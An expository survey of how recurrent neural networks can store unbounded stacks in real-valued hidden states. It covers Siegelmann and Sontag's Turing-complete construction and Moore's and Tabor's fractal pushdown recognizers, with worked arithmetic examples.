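# Fractal and analog encodings of unbounded stacks in the hidden states of neural networks

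## Background: how one number can hold a stack

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and stores what it retains of the earlier symbols in its hidden state, a fixed-length list of real numbers. Many sequences, from computer programs to sentences with clauses inside clauses, have a nested structure, and the standard device for handling nesting is a stack, a memory that can grow without limit. A fixed-length list can in principle hold such a stack, because a single real number has infinitely many digits and each digit can store one symbol. Since about 1990, researchers have proposed several such codes, proved what networks that use them could compute, and looked for them in networks trained on examples.

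### Stacks and pushdown automata

A stack is a memory in which only the most recently added remaining symbol, called the top, can be read or removed. Adding a symbol is called a push, and removing one is called a pop. If a program pushes 2, then 7, then 3, the top is 3. One pop exposes the 7, and another exposes the 2. Symbols leave in the reverse of the order they were added. Nested structures need this order because the bracket or clause that opened last must close first.

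A finite-state machine has a finite set of states and a table that gives the next state for each pair of current state and input symbol. A pushdown automaton is a finite-state machine with a stack. Its moves also depend on the top of the stack, and each move may push or pop. A formal language is a set of strings. Finite-state machines recognize the regular languages, and pushdown automata recognize exactly the context-free languages, a larger class that includes virtually all computer languages. Wiles, Blair and Bodén explain in *Representation Beyond Finite States*, a survey chapter on recurrent networks, that this added power comes from the stack, whose depth has no bound.

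### Three test languages

Most work on stacks in networks uses a few simple languages. The simplest is aⁿbⁿ, some number of a's followed by the same number of b's (ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on). A pushdown automaton pushes a symbol for each a, pops one for each b, and accepts if the stack runs empty just as the string ends. No finite-state machine can recognize the whole language, because it would need a different state for every n. Wiles and colleagues point out that a machine with 22 states accepts the strings with n from 0 to 10 and no others, so it rejects the string with n = 11, which anyone who had seen the pattern would accept.

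Every symbol on the stack is the same here, so only the height of the stack matters, and one whole number can replace it.

Dyck-k is the language of correctly nested brackets of k types. With two types, ([])() belongs to it and ([)] does not. Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory*, use it as their model of hierarchy because a theorem by Chomsky and Schützenberger shows that every context-free language can be built from some Dyck-k. Dyck-1 needs only a count of the brackets still open. That count is not enough for two types, because the depth runs 1, 2, 1, 0 in both ([)] and ([]). Separate counts for round and square brackets also fail, because they don't record the order in which the brackets were opened. In ([)], both counts return to zero without ever going negative.

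In the mirror language each string consists of a first half followed by its own reversal, as in abba or abbbba. A machine has to store the first half and then compare it, backwards, with the second. (Nothing in such a string shows where the middle is, which defeats any pushdown automaton that has only one possible move at each step. A marker, as in abb#bba, removes that difficulty and leaves the demand on memory as it was.)

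These languages differ in how many situations a memory has to distinguish. For aⁿbⁿ, there is one situation at each depth. For Dyck-k, there are k^m at depth m, because each list of m open brackets requires a different sequence of closing brackets. The mirror language over two letters has 2^m after m letters. To handle every depth up to 20, a counter needs 21 states, while a memory for two types of bracket needs 2,097,151.

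A counter code is a hidden state that records how many items are stored but not which ones. Success on aⁿbⁿ or Dyck-1, even with very long strings, is evidence of at most a counter code, because counting is enough to recognize either language.

### Recurrent networks and the finite-state limit

A recurrent network computes its hidden state by one rule, applied at every step:

h(t) = f(h(t−1), x(t))

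Here x(t) is a vector that represents the t-th input symbol, h(t) is the hidden state after that symbol, and f is a function that stays the same throughout the string. The simplest design, the simple recurrent or Elman network, uses h(t) = σ(W h(t−1) + U x(t) + b). Training adjusts the matrices W and U and the vector b, and σ squashes each component to between 0 and 1. Another function turns the hidden state into an output, which is a decision to accept or reject the whole string in a recognition task and a prediction of the next symbol in a prediction task. On a stream of aⁿbⁿ strings, no network can predict the first b of each string, since n is arbitrary, but a network that has counted the a's can predict the remaining b's and the a that starts the next string.

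Since the alphabet is finite, f amounts to a finite set of maps from hidden states to hidden states, one for each symbol. Reading the string aab means applying the map for a twice and then the map for b.

If the network has D units and each takes only values that p bits can express, it has at most 2^(pD) different hidden states. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, state as a proposition that such a network is equivalent to a finite-state machine with that many states. Two units of 32 bits give 2^64 states, about 18 billion billion. Even so, on aⁿbⁿ two different counts must eventually share a hidden state, and from then on the network treats them alike. The lecture notes *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) conclude more generally that every model on a real computer is at most finite-state.

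Wiles and colleagues argue that it still makes sense to ask about stacks in networks, even though a network with finite precision is strictly a finite-state machine. A computer with finite memory is one too, yet nobody describes it by a table of its states. It is more useful to treat it as a machine of unlimited power that breaks down beyond a certain size of input. Similarly, a network might follow the rule of a context-free language until its precision runs out. The comparison is fair, but it helps only if the network does follow such a rule, which has to be tested by experiment for each network.

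A network of fixed size must make finer distinctions between hidden states to hold deeper stacks. To represent every stack of depth m over k symbols, a single unit with values between 0 and 1 needs k^m different values, so the two closest are at most 1/(k^m − 1) apart. With two symbols and a depth of 20, that is less than a millionth. With D units, the spacing shrinks more slowly, roughly as k^(−m/D), but still exponentially in the depth. A unit with no upper limit could keep its values at least 1 apart, but they would have to range up to about k^m, which takes just as many digits. In either case, each level of the stack requires a fixed number of bits.

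A network can hold a stack in far fewer units than there are possible stacks, because units can work in combination. *The Neural Network Pushdown Automaton* (2017), which describes a network with an external stack, estimates that an internal stack requires about N^L neurons or weights, for N symbols and depth L, and regards this as a severe limit on the idea. But N^L is the number of possible stacks, and the network needs that many units only if each stack has its own. Hewitt and colleagues prove that, at fixed precision, a number of units proportional to m log k is enough for Dyck-k up to depth m. For 100,000 types of bracket and a depth of 3, they compare 10^20 units in a similarly wasteful construction with 150 in their own network.

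Their network reserves more units for each additional level of the stack. The codes described below use a fixed number of units and store additional levels in the digits of a number.

### The digits of a number as a stack

Let the number 0.372 stand for a stack with 3 on top, 7 below it and 2 at the bottom. To push 5, divide by ten, which gives 0.0372, and add 0.5. The result is 0.5372. To read the top, multiply by ten and take the whole part: 5.372 gives 5. To pop, multiply by ten and drop the whole part, which restores 0.372. For a digit s, then,

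push: h → (h + s)/10

pop: h → 10h − s

and the empty stack is 0. The digit 0 cannot serve as a symbol, because 0.37 and 0.370 are the same number; that leaves nine symbols, and a larger base would allow more. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* works through the case of two symbols, with the digit 1 for the symbol 0 and the digit 3 for the symbol 1. The stack 00110111, whose top is at the right, becomes 0.33313311.

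The same two digits are enough for Dyck-2. With 1 for an open round bracket and 3 for an open square one, the string ([()]) takes the number through these values:

| Symbol read | Operation | Number afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| ( | push 1 | 0.1 |
| [ | push 3 | 0.31 |
| ( | push 1 | 0.131 |
| ) | pop 1 | 0.31 |
| ] | pop 3 | 0.1 |
| ) | pop 1 | 0 |

If the fourth symbol had been a closing square bracket, the machine would have rejected the string at that point because the leading digit would have been 1 instead of the required 3.

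An analog stack code stores a stack's contents in the values of continuous units, with deeper symbols at finer scales. The decimal scheme is one of a narrower class called digit-shift codes. In these codes, a push shrinks the old value and adds a leading digit, and a pop removes that digit and expands the rest.

### The same code as a fractal

Pushing 5 onto the stacks 0.372 and 0.379 gives 0.5372 and 0.5379, which reduces the distance between them from 0.007 to 0.0007. Each push of the same symbol onto two stacks multiplies the distance between them by the contraction factor, α, which is 1/10 in the decimal code. After m such pushes, the distance is α^m times the original.

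A pop must exactly undo a push, so it expands distances by 1/α. If it multiplied by 9.9 instead of 10, popping the 5 from 0.5372 would leave 0.318… instead of 0.372, and the second remaining symbol would be 1 instead of 7. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Relationship between Symbolic and Non-symbolic Computation* (Tabor, 2009) gives matching contraction and expansion as the condition under which simple maps of this type produce context-free languages.

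A finite set of maps that one may apply in any order is an iterated function system. The two pushes of the bracket example, h → (h + 1)/10 and h → (h + 3)/10, form one. Both contract, and when all the maps of such a system contract, the points to which they lead form a fractal. (Mathematicians usually reserve the term for contracting maps. Wiles and colleagues use it for all the input maps of a network, including those that expand.)

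Every stack with 1 on top lies between 0.1 and 0.1333…, and every stack with 3 on top lies between 0.3 and 0.3333…, with a gap between the two ranges. The same pattern repeats inside the first range at a tenth of the size. Stacks that begin 1, 1 lie between 0.11 and 0.11333…, and those that begin 1, 3 lie between 0.13 and 0.1333…, again with a gap between them. This repetition never ends, so the numbers with an endless expansion in 1s and 3s form a Cantor set, a fractal with gaps at every scale. Finite stacks get closer to this set as they grow deeper. The gaps allow a unit to read the top symbol without perfect accuracy, which is why *On the Practical Ability of Recurrent Neural Networks to Recognize Hierarchical Languages* (2020) also uses only the digits 1 and 3, in base 4.

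A fractal code is a digit-shift code viewed as a set of points, in which the region for each top symbol contains a smaller copy of the whole set. The code can use more than one dimension. With two units, for example, four symbols could each be assigned a corner of a square, and each corner would contain a smaller copy of the square with its own four corners.

Counters also use contraction and expansion. A unit can count by starting at 1, halving its value for every a and doubling it for every b. Its value is 1/8 after aaa and returns to 1 after three b's. Doubling reverses halving exactly, as popping reverses pushing in the decimal code, but the counter has only one point for each depth, and these points form a single sequence that approaches zero. In a stack code, the points branch k ways at every level, one for each stack symbol.

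### Three questions

For each proposal and experiment, we can ask whether a network can implement such a code, whether training produces it, and how we could tell if it did.

A construction shows that a network can implement a stack by specifying the weights, or at least the maps, and proving that the hidden state follows the stack at every step. The arithmetic above is not a complete construction, because a network must also use its own units to select between pushing and popping, with the same weights at every step.

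A proof of this kind shows little about the result of training, which adjusts the weights step by step to reduce errors on examples and may settle on a different solution. Hewitt and colleagues distinguish what a network can express from what it learns in practice. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* goes further, stating that trained networks do not arrive at hidden states like those in its own hand-built networks for finite-state machines.

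The last question is the hardest, because different codes can produce the same answers. Wiles and colleagues propose testing a trained network on strings more deeply nested than any it has seen. Passing this test shows that the network has not just memorized cases, but on aⁿbⁿ a network that only counts can also pass. Evidence for a stack code must show that the hidden state differs between stacks of equal height but different contents, that deeper symbols are encoded at finer scales, and that the network uses those differences when it pops.

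## Siegelmann and Sontag's network: a Turing machine with each stack in one rational number

The decimal stack described above had no controller, meaning units in the network that choose at each step whether to push or pop. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag, then at Rutgers University, added one in a series of papers between 1991 and 1995. They proved that a recurrent network with a fixed number of units can compute anything a Turing machine can. The network's memory consists of two or more stacks, each stored as a single rational number.

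A Turing machine is a finite-state machine with an unbounded tape of cells. At each step, a head reads the symbol in one cell, writes a symbol there and moves one cell left or right. A finite table specifies what to do for each pair of state and symbol. Turing machines can compute every function that a computer program can, so they are more powerful than pushdown automata, which have only one stack.

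### The units and the stack operations

Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, use a very simple kind of unit. The hidden state x changes by the rule

x(t+1) = σ(A x(t) + B u(t) + c)

where the entries of A, B and c are rational numbers. The input u(t) has two binary lines, one for the symbols and one that stays at 1 for as long as symbols keep arriving. The function σ acts on each unit separately and clamps its value to the range from 0 to 1:

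σ(z) = 0 if z < 0; z if 0 ≤ z ≤ 1; 1 if z > 1

σ leaves values in that range unchanged, so a unit can store a fraction exactly and do arithmetic on it, as the construction requires. The construction also needs yes-or-no tests, which the same kind of unit can compute because σ outputs exactly 0 or 1 for values outside the range.

A stack of bits a₁a₂…aₖ, with a₁ on top, becomes the number

q = (2a₁+1)/4 + (2a₂+1)/4² + … + (2aₖ+1)/4ᵏ

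This is a digit-shift code in base 4 with a contraction factor of 1/4. The bit 0 becomes the digit 1, the bit 1 becomes the digit 3, and the empty stack is 0. Each stack operation is then a weighted sum, with σ applied where the result has to be a bit:

| Operation | Formula |
|---|---|
| Read the top | top = σ(4q − 2) |
| Test whether the stack holds anything | σ(4q) |
| Push the bit a | q → q/4 + (2a+1)/4 |
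| Pop | q → 4q − (2·top + 1) |

The stack 1,0,1 has the base-4 digits 3, 1, 3, so q = 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 55/64. Its top is σ(220/64 − 2) = σ(1.4375) = 1. Pushing a 0 gives 55/256 + 1/4 = 119/256, which has the digits 1, 3, 1, 3. The top is now σ(476/256 − 2) = 0, because the argument is negative. Popping gives 4 × 119/256 − 1 = 220/256 = 55/64, which encodes the original stack.

### Why the digits are 1 and 3

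A stack with 0 on top has a value of at least 1/4 and less than 1/2, whatever lies below the top, and a stack with 1 on top has a value of at least 3/4 and less than 1. The function σ(4q − 2) is 0 up to q = 1/2, rises in a straight line across the gap between these ranges, and reaches 1 at q = 3/4, so its output is exactly 0 or 1 for every stack. The test for an empty stack, σ(4q), works the same way because it rises between 0 and 1/4, and no stack has a value strictly between them.

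Siegelmann and Sontag note that a unit with fixed weights could not read the top symbol of every stack if the stacks were encoded in ordinary binary. In base 2, a stack with a 0 on top of m ones has the value 1/2 − 1/2^(m+1), while a stack that holds a single 1 has the value 1/2. To tell these apart, a unit would have to go from 0 to 1 over a distance of 1/2^(m+1). The slope it needs doubles with each additional symbol, so no fixed weight is large enough for every depth. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, point out that with an infinite tape the two values are equal, because 0.0111… and 0.1 are the same binary number, and that a network of continuous units cannot read the first bit because the operation is discontinuous.

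Base 3 does not help either. The digit 0 is as unusable here as in the decimal code, which leaves only 1 and 2. Since 0.1222… equals 0.2 in base 3, there is no gap between the codes that start with 1 and those that start with 2. Four is the smallest whole-number base with two nonzero digits that are not adjacent.

The gap makes reading exact, but each symbol still adds two binary digits to q, and the proof assumes that the network keeps all of them, which floating-point arithmetic does not do. (Some other proofs of Turing completeness avoid growing precision altogether.)

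### Two stacks as a tape

A machine with one stack can reach a deep symbol only by discarding everything above it. A second stack can store the symbols removed from the first. Two stacks can represent a tape if one holds the cells to the left of the head, with the nearest cell on top, and the other holds the cell under the head and everything to its right.

Suppose the tape reads 1 1 0 **1** 0 0, with the head on the bold symbol. The left stack is 0,1,1, encoded as 31/64, and the right stack is 1,0,0, encoded as 53/64. To write a 0 and move right, the machine pops the right stack and pushes a 0 onto the left one. The right stack becomes 4 × 53/64 − 3 = 5/16, which encodes 0,0, and the left becomes 31/256 + 1/4 = 95/256, which encodes 0,0,1,1. To move left, the machine pops a symbol from the left stack and pushes it onto the right one. An empty stack means the head has reached a blank part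 of the tape, so the tape can grow in both directions without new units.

### Control without multiplication

The network must also implement the machine's table of rules. Under a typical rule, a machine in state 5 with a 1 on top of the first stack and an empty second stack pushes 0 onto the first stack and goes to state 2. Siegelmann and Sontag represent the state with a group of binary units, at most one of which is on.

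To detect the condition of a rule, the network has to combine several bits by a logical "and", which for bits is a product. A unit that only adds its inputs can do this with a suitable bias:

l₁ · l₂ · … · lₖ = σ(l₁ + l₂ + … + lₖ − k + 1)

The argument is 1 when all k bits are 1 and at most 0 otherwise. Any function of bits is a sum of such products, so a layer of these units followed by a weighted sum can compute any table of rules. A stack has only three readings (empty, 0 on top, 1 on top), so a machine with two stacks needs nine such units for each state.

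Carrying out the operation is harder, because one factor is now a fraction. The network has four candidates for the next value of a stack: leave it alone, push 0, push 1 or pop. It also has four control bits c₁ to c₄, exactly one of which is 1. The next value is

c₁·q + c₂·(q/4 + 1/4) + c₃·(q/4 + 3/4) + c₄·(4q − 2·top − 1)

and each term multiplies one activation by another. A network of the standard kind multiplies activations only by fixed weights. Siegelmann and Sontag avoid the product by using σ as a gate. For any bit c and any v between 0 and 1,

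c·v = σ(v + c − 1)

If the control bit c is 1, it cancels the inhibitory −1 and the unit outputs v. If c is 0, the argument is v − 1, which is never positive, so the unit outputs 0.

For the stack 55/64, the four candidates are 55/64, 119/256, 247/256 and 7/16. If the rule is to push 0, the control bits are 0, 1, 0, 0, and the four gates output 0, 119/256, 0 and 0, which add up to the new stack, 119/256.

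The unit y that loads the input is an especially simple case. Its rule is

y → σ(y/4 + (2u₁+1)/4 + u₂ − 1)

where u₁ is the incoming bit and u₂ is the line that signals the presence of input. While u₂ is 1, every incoming bit goes onto a stack in y. When u₂ drops to 0, y returns to 0, and by then the network has passed the finished number on to the first stack. The input arrives in reverse order, so that its first symbol ends up on top.

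### What "real time" means

In the 1992 network, one step of the simulated machine takes four updates. The first reads the stacks, the second identifies the current combination of state and stack readings, the third computes the new state and the four gated candidates, and the fourth adds the candidates. A computation of T steps on an input of length n therefore takes 4T updates plus a number proportional to n. A small counter that repeats every four updates prevents an intermediate value from registering as a signal that the machine has halted.

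In her doctoral thesis, *Foundations of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Siegelmann (1993) reduces the four updates to one. The network computes the top and emptiness test of each candidate at the same time as the candidate itself, so reading needs no separate update. This leaves two layers. She then makes the units of one layer only add, without σ, and converts the result into a standard single-layer network. The total time is T plus a term proportional to n. "Real time" here means that the network makes one update for each step of the machine after the input has been loaded.

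### From multiplying units to 25 units

Before Siegelmann and Sontag, Jordan Pollack described a universal machine with a fixed number of units in his 1987 dissertation. His "neuring machine" had two kinds of unit, one linear and one with a hard threshold. It too encoded a stack in an activation value, but its units multiplied their inputs by one another. Pollack conjectured that a universal machine needed this multiplication. According to Siegelmann, people working on neural networks widely accepted the conjecture for a time, and it was the main reason for their interest in networks with multiplying units. Siegelmann and Sontag's network disproves it by using the gate σ(v + c − 1) in place of multiplication.

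The first refutation, Siegelmann and Sontag's *Turing Computability with Neural Nets* (1991), starts from a machine with three unary stacks, which hold only one kind of symbol and so act as counters. A stack of height s is the binary fraction 0.11…1 with s ones. A push is q → q/2 + 1/2 and a pop is q → 2q − 1. The paper does not yet use the base-4 code, although Bournez and colleagues date that code to 1991. Three counters are enough to simulate any Turing machine, but they are very slow, because a tape of n bits turns into a whole number that can be as large as 2ⁿ and a counter changes by only one at a time. In a later note on the paper, Siegelmann and Sontag describe the slowdown as exponential. They put the size of a universal network, one that can run any program given to it as input, at fewer than 100,000 units.

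Binary stacks removed the slowdown and most of the units. For a machine with one tape and s states in addition to the initial one, the 1992 construction needs 12s + 50 units. Siegelmann and Sontag started from Marvin Minsky's universal Turing machine with four tape symbols and seven states, and estimated that an equivalent machine with two binary stacks needs s = 84. That gives 1,058 units, which they considered a very conservative figure. The journal version, *On the computational power of neural nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1995), gives a real-time simulation with 886 units. Other researchers later reduced the number to 96 and then to 25. Another later construction uses only three analog units and makes the rest binary, which is consistent with the original network, where only the stacks need fractions.

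This construction relies on σ being exactly linear between 0 and 1. The smooth sigmoid of the simple recurrent network distorts the values that pass through it and never outputs exactly 1, so the formulas above do not work for it. A later proof, to which Siegelmann contributed, shows that noiseless networks of smooth sigmoid units are also universal.

Siegelmann and Sontag show that, because these networks are universal, no algorithm can decide for every network of this type whether a given unit will ever take the value 0, or whether the network will ever settle into a fixed state. The first question is decidable if all units have hard thresholds, because the network then has only finitely many states.

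### Rational weights and real weights

The weights in the construction are simple rational numbers, and only the hidden state contains numbers with long expansions. For the linear-time simulation in her thesis, Siegelmann needs only fractions with a denominator of at most 4 and a numerator between −4 and 8.

Her thesis also works out what happens with other kinds of weights:

| Weights | Languages recognized, with no limit on time | Languages recognized in polynomial time |
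|---|---|---|
| Integers | the regular languages | the regular languages |
| Rational numbers | those that a Turing machine can decide | P, those that a Turing machine can decide in polynomial time |
| Real numbers | all languages | P/poly |

The network is a finite-state machine if its weights are integers, because every unit is then always at 0 or 1. With arbitrary real weights, it can compute functions that no Turing machine can, though this result depends on a strong assumption.

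A language belongs to the class P/poly if, for each input length n, there is a logic circuit that gives the right answer for all strings of that length, and the circuits grow only polynomially with n. There need not be a program that produces these circuits, so the class includes some languages that no program can decide. *Analog Computation via Neural Networks* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1994) describes a network of about 1,000 units in which a single weight encodes the circuits for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, in order, as digits in base 9. Only the digits 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 appear, which leaves gaps between them as in the base-4 code. The network retrieves the circuit for the length of its input and runs it. Every language has a family of circuits if their size is unlimited, so with exponential time the network can recognize any language using only one irrational weight.

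In other words, the weight already contains the answers before the computation begins. For an undecidable language, no program can print the digits of that weight, so no training procedure on a digital computer could find it, and the network has to use it with unlimited precision. Siegelmann and Sontag defend this assumption by analogy with physics. The motion of a mass on a spring depends on the true values of stiffness and friction, whether or not anyone can measure or compute them. They add that rational constants would produce the same qualitative behavior over any finite time. Similarly, rational weights are enough for inputs up to any given length, and the network gains extra power only if the same weights have to work for inputs of every length. Stack codes need only rational weights, so they do not depend on any of this.

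### Two descendants from 2026

Bournez and colleagues use the digits 1 and 3 in a network of a different shape, a feedforward network whose output becomes its next input and whose layers each have at most four units. The units compute ReLU(z) = max(0, z), the most common activation function in current networks. Of the four numbers fed back, the first holds the tape to the left of the head. The second holds the machine's state in its first few digits and the rest of the tape in the digits after them. The third is scratch space, and the fourth is a warning flag.

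They prove that for every Turing machine M, some network of this kind simulates M exactly. If the network starts from the code of a tape, then after C·t passes, where C is a constant that depends on M, it holds the code of M's configuration after t steps. They also prove that the flag detects invalid starting points. The flag begins at 0 and stays there as long as the state digits are valid and every tape digit read so far is a 1 or a 3. Once it rises, it never comes down. For example, if the first number is 0.6, its leading base-4 digit is 2, so the flag rises on the first pass.

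Width 4 means that each layer has at most four units, and the number of layers grows polynomially with the size of M. An earlier network by Bournez and others simulates a Turing machine at width 3, but its behavior on numbers that are not codes is unspecified. The fourth unit of width is used for the flag, and Bournez and colleagues do not claim that four is the minimum. They also state that the theorem does not cover tolerance to error. The simulation is exact on exact codes, but there is no guarantee for a number that is only close to a code.

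They are interested in verification, the question of whether any starting point in a region, such as a small box around an image, leads to a bad output. Almost no point in such a box is a valid code. They use the flag to show that the question is NP-complete for their networks if the number of passes has a limit written in unary, and undecidable if there is no limit.

Bournez and colleagues prove that a ReLU network cannot convert arbitrary real numbers into valid codes before it starts computing. The Cantor set of codes has a gap between any two of its points. These gaps let a unit read the top digit, but they also mean that the set's only connected parts are single points. A continuous map sends an interval, which is connected, to a connected set, so any continuous map from an interval into the Cantor set is constant. ReLU networks compute only continuous maps, so one that output only valid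 codes would give every number in an interval the same code.

Abadie, Hutter and Bölcskei (2026), in *Recurrent neural networks approximate continuous functions*, ran into the same obstacle. They wanted one fixed network that takes a real number x between −1 and 1 and comes ever closer to f(x) the longer it runs. A simulated Turing machine would need x as a string of bits in the Cantor code, but no network can do this conversion in a finite number of updates. They therefore use one part of the hidden state to simulate a Turing machine in the usual code, and another to hold x unconverted and apply the piecewise-linear operations that the machine selects. A hidden state of 5,320 units is enough for every continuous function f on this interval. Since the size does not depend on f, the weights must contain all the information about f. As in the 1994 result, they may be arbitrary real numbers.

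The obstacle does not arise for languages, because an alphabet is a finite set of separate symbols and the loading unit above builds a valid code from them one push at a time. The obstacle would matter for a network that had to store continuous measurements, such as sound samples, on this type of stack.

### Construction and learning

None of these results concerns learning. Siegelmann and Sontag say at the start of the 1991 paper that they are leaving aside training and practicality. The weights come from the rule table of an already designed machine, and no examples are used. Bournez and colleagues list trained and constrained networks among their open problems. They single out networks that training has restricted to maps that never increase distances, as some current designs require. Such a network could still push, but it could not multiply by 4 to bring the next digit to the front.

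## Moore's and Tabor's automata: context-free languages computed on a fractal

Siegelmann and Sontag's network loads its whole input, then computes for as long as necessary. Cristopher Moore asked what a continuous system can recognize if it gets only one step per symbol and has to accept or reject the string when it ends. Whitney Tabor used similar systems to arrange the stacks of a pushdown automaton on a fractal in several dimensions. Both specified their maps by hand.

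### One map for each symbol

*Dynamical recognizers* (Moore, 1998) defines a recognizer as a d-dimensional real space, a map from that space to itself for each input symbol, a start point and an accepting region. To read the word abca, the recognizer applies the maps for a, b, c and a in order, beginning at the start point. It accepts the word if the final point lies in the accepting region. For example, suppose the space is the real line, the start point is 0, a adds 1, b subtracts 1, and the accepting region is all numbers greater than or equal to 0. This recognizer accepts the strings with at least as many a's as b's.

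The term "dynamical recognizer" comes from Jordan Pollack, who in 1991 trained networks with multiplicative units on strings inside and outside a language. *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers* reports that Pollack observed fractal-like sets of hidden states in these networks, and that such networks can learn non-regular languages. A fractal set of states is weak evidence of a stack, because contracting maps produce fractals whether or not the network pops symbols. Moore leaves training aside and asks which languages each class of maps can recognize.

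The maps must be limited, because otherwise they could contain the answers. Moore shows that any language has a recognizer that uses exponentials, sines and arbitrary real constants, because a single constant can list the answers in its digits. Siegelmann and Sontag's networks with real weights have the same power for the same reason. Stacks need only piecewise-linear maps with rational coefficients, which apply a finite number of linear rules, each on its own part of the space.

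### A stack that records its own mistakes

For a stack with m symbols, numbered 1 to m, Moore uses these maps:

pushᵢ(x) = αx + (1 − α)·i/m

popᵢ(x) = (x − (1 − α)·i/m)/α

The contraction factor α is at most 1/(3m + 1). With three symbols and α = 1/10, the maps become (x + 3i)/10 and 10x − 3i. If the empty stack is 0, they produce the decimal code from the background section with the digits 3, 6 and 9.

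The Dyck-3 recognizer needs no controller because each opening bracket has its own push map and each closing bracket its own pop map, so the input symbol alone selects the operation. The recognizer must still detect a closing bracket of the wrong type. If the top symbol is i and the machine pops j, the resulting point is 3|i − j| from the correct one when α = 1/(3m + 1), and further away when α is smaller. Since the correct point lies between 0 and 1, the wrong one is always at least 2 away from zero. Popping j from the empty stack gives −3j or less, which is just as easy to detect.

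The mistake may not last until the end of the string, however. In ( ] [ ) the machine pops a square bracket that is not there and then pushes one, which cancels the error. Moore therefore adds a second variable, y, which starts at 0 and becomes the larger of |x| and |y| at every step:

| Symbol read | Operation | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| ( | push 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| ] | pop 2 | −3 | 3 |
| [ | push 2 | 0.3 | 3 |
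| ) | pop 1 | 0 | 3 |

The recognizer accepts only if x = 0 and y is at most 1, so it rejects this string even though x has returned to its starting value. Because the margin of 2 is wide, the smooth rule y → (x² + y²)/2 can also keep the record. If x and y are both between 0 and 1, the new y is too, and once y reaches 2 it never falls below 2.

### Where guessing is necessary

Brackets are an easy case because the machine can choose each move without reading the stack. In other deterministic pushdown automata, the move depends on the top stack symbol. Piecewise-linear maps can handle this by applying a different rule in each top symbol's region, so Moore's recognizers cover all deterministic context-free languages. For the remaining context-free languages, Moore allows several maps per input symbol, and the recognizer accepts if some sequence of choices ends in the accepting region.

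He also proves that the choices are sometimes unavoidable. One example is the set of strings that consist of a list of words, a marker, and one of the listed words in reverse. A pushdown automaton can guess which word will return and push only that one. When a deterministic recognizer reaches the marker, its current point must already determine the answer for every possible last word, whatever set of words the list contained.

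If there are N words of a given length, there are 2^N such sets, and each requires a different region of the space. N grows exponentially with word length, so the number of sets grows doubly exponentially. The number of regions that piecewise-linear maps can separate in a space of fixed dimension grows only exponentially, so there are too few regions for long enough words. The same holds for polynomial maps of any fixed degree. Unlimited precision does not help, because a real number could store the whole list but the maps could not search it while the last word arrives.

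### One point for each stack

A stack code fails if it maps two different stacks to the same point. In the three-symbol code, this would happen if the machine started at 1, because pushing symbol 3 gives (1 + 9)/10 = 1. The empty stack and the stacks 3, 33 and 333 would all be encoded as 1. Tabor (2000), in *Fractal Encoding of Context Free Grammars in Connectionist Networks*, gives this example and a general condition that rules out such collisions.

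Let w₁ to w_N be the push maps, each of them one-to-one. A set O is a pooling set if

- every push maps O into O, and
- the images of O under two different pushes have no point in common.

Tabor uses the term "crest" for the part of O that no push reaches. By his lemma, if the start point lies in the crest, different stacks correspond to different points.

To prove this, suppose two different stacks share a point. As long as their top symbols agree, we can undo the push on both, and the stacks still share a point because the maps are one-to-one. Eventually either the top symbols differ or one stack is empty. If the top symbols differ, the shared point lies in two disjoint images, which is impossible. If one stack is empty, the start point lies in the image of a push, which is impossible because the start point belongs to the crest.

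For the three-symbol code, the interval from 0 to 1 is a pooling set, and its images are the intervals 0.3 to 0.4, 0.6 to 0.7 and 0.9 to 1. The values 0 and 1/2 are in the crest, and 1 is not. Tabor gives 1/2 as the starting value for Moore's machine for any number of symbols, but that value fails for two. With m = 2 and α = 1/7, push₁(1/2) = 1/14 + 3/7 = 1/2, so the value is the same whether or not the machine has pushed symbol 1. Starting at 0 avoids the problem.

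The lemma does not require the pushes to contract. Tabor's counterexample starts at 1/2 and uses ½(1 + √(1 − x)) and ½(1 − √(1 − x)) as the two pushes. The second push moves 0.98 and 0.99 to about 0.429 and 0.45, which roughly doubles the distance between them. Popping either symbol applies the logistic map x → 4x(1 − x), a standard example of chaos.

### Pushdown dynamical automata

Tabor's general device, the dynamical automaton, differs from Moore's recognizer only in that it divides the space into a finite number of compartments and has a table specifying which maps each input symbol may trigger in each compartment. If the table has no entry for a symbol in a compartment, that symbol cannot occur there. The automaton therefore rejects an ungrammatical string at the first impossible symbol and needs no variable like y. This makes it similar to a network that predicts the next symbol.

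In a pushdown dynamical automaton, every map is a push that satisfies the uniqueness condition, the exact inverse of such a push, a switch between control states, or a combination of these. Each control state has its own copy of the fractal, and a switch moves the current point to the corresponding place on another copy. The compartment containing the point depends only on the control state and the top stack symbol.

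Tabor proves that these automata recognize exactly the context-free languages. To encode a pushdown automaton, he assigns each combination of control state and stack its own point and copies the automaton's rules into the table. Conversely, he recovers a pushdown automaton by reading the rules back from the table. The table may allow several maps for the same symbol, so the theorem includes the languages that require nondeterminism. This converse is nearly true by definition, because Tabor admits only maps that act as stack operations. He notes that other dynamical automata also generate context-free languages, but the theorem does not identify them.

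### One dimension for each stack symbol

In Moore's code a larger alphabet makes every push shrink distances more. With 100 symbols, α is at most 1/301, which costs more than eight binary digits per level of the stack. Tabor's code gives each symbol a coordinate of its own:

wₙ(x) = x/2 + eₙ/2

Here eₙ is the vector with 1 in position n and 0 elsewhere, and every coordinate starts at 1/2. With two symbols, the starting vector is (1/2, 1/2). Pushing 1 gives (3/4, 1/4), and pushing 2 on top of it gives (3/8, 5/8). Doubling the vector and subtracting e₂ pops the 2 and restores (3/4, 1/4). The top symbol is the one whose coordinate is above 1/2.

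The pooling set is the inside of the unit cube. After a push of n, coordinate n lies between 1/2 and 1 and the others lie between 0 and 1/2, so the images of different pushes never overlap, and no push reaches the center. Every push halves distances regardless of the size of the alphabet, so each unit needs only one more binary digit per level. That is less precision per unit than Moore's single number needs, but 100 symbols require 100 units, which together use far more digits.

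The lemma would allow fewer units if each symbol had a corner of the cube instead of an axis. A push would then move the point halfway toward that corner, and the images would still be separate. Seven units give 128 corners, enough for 128 symbols.

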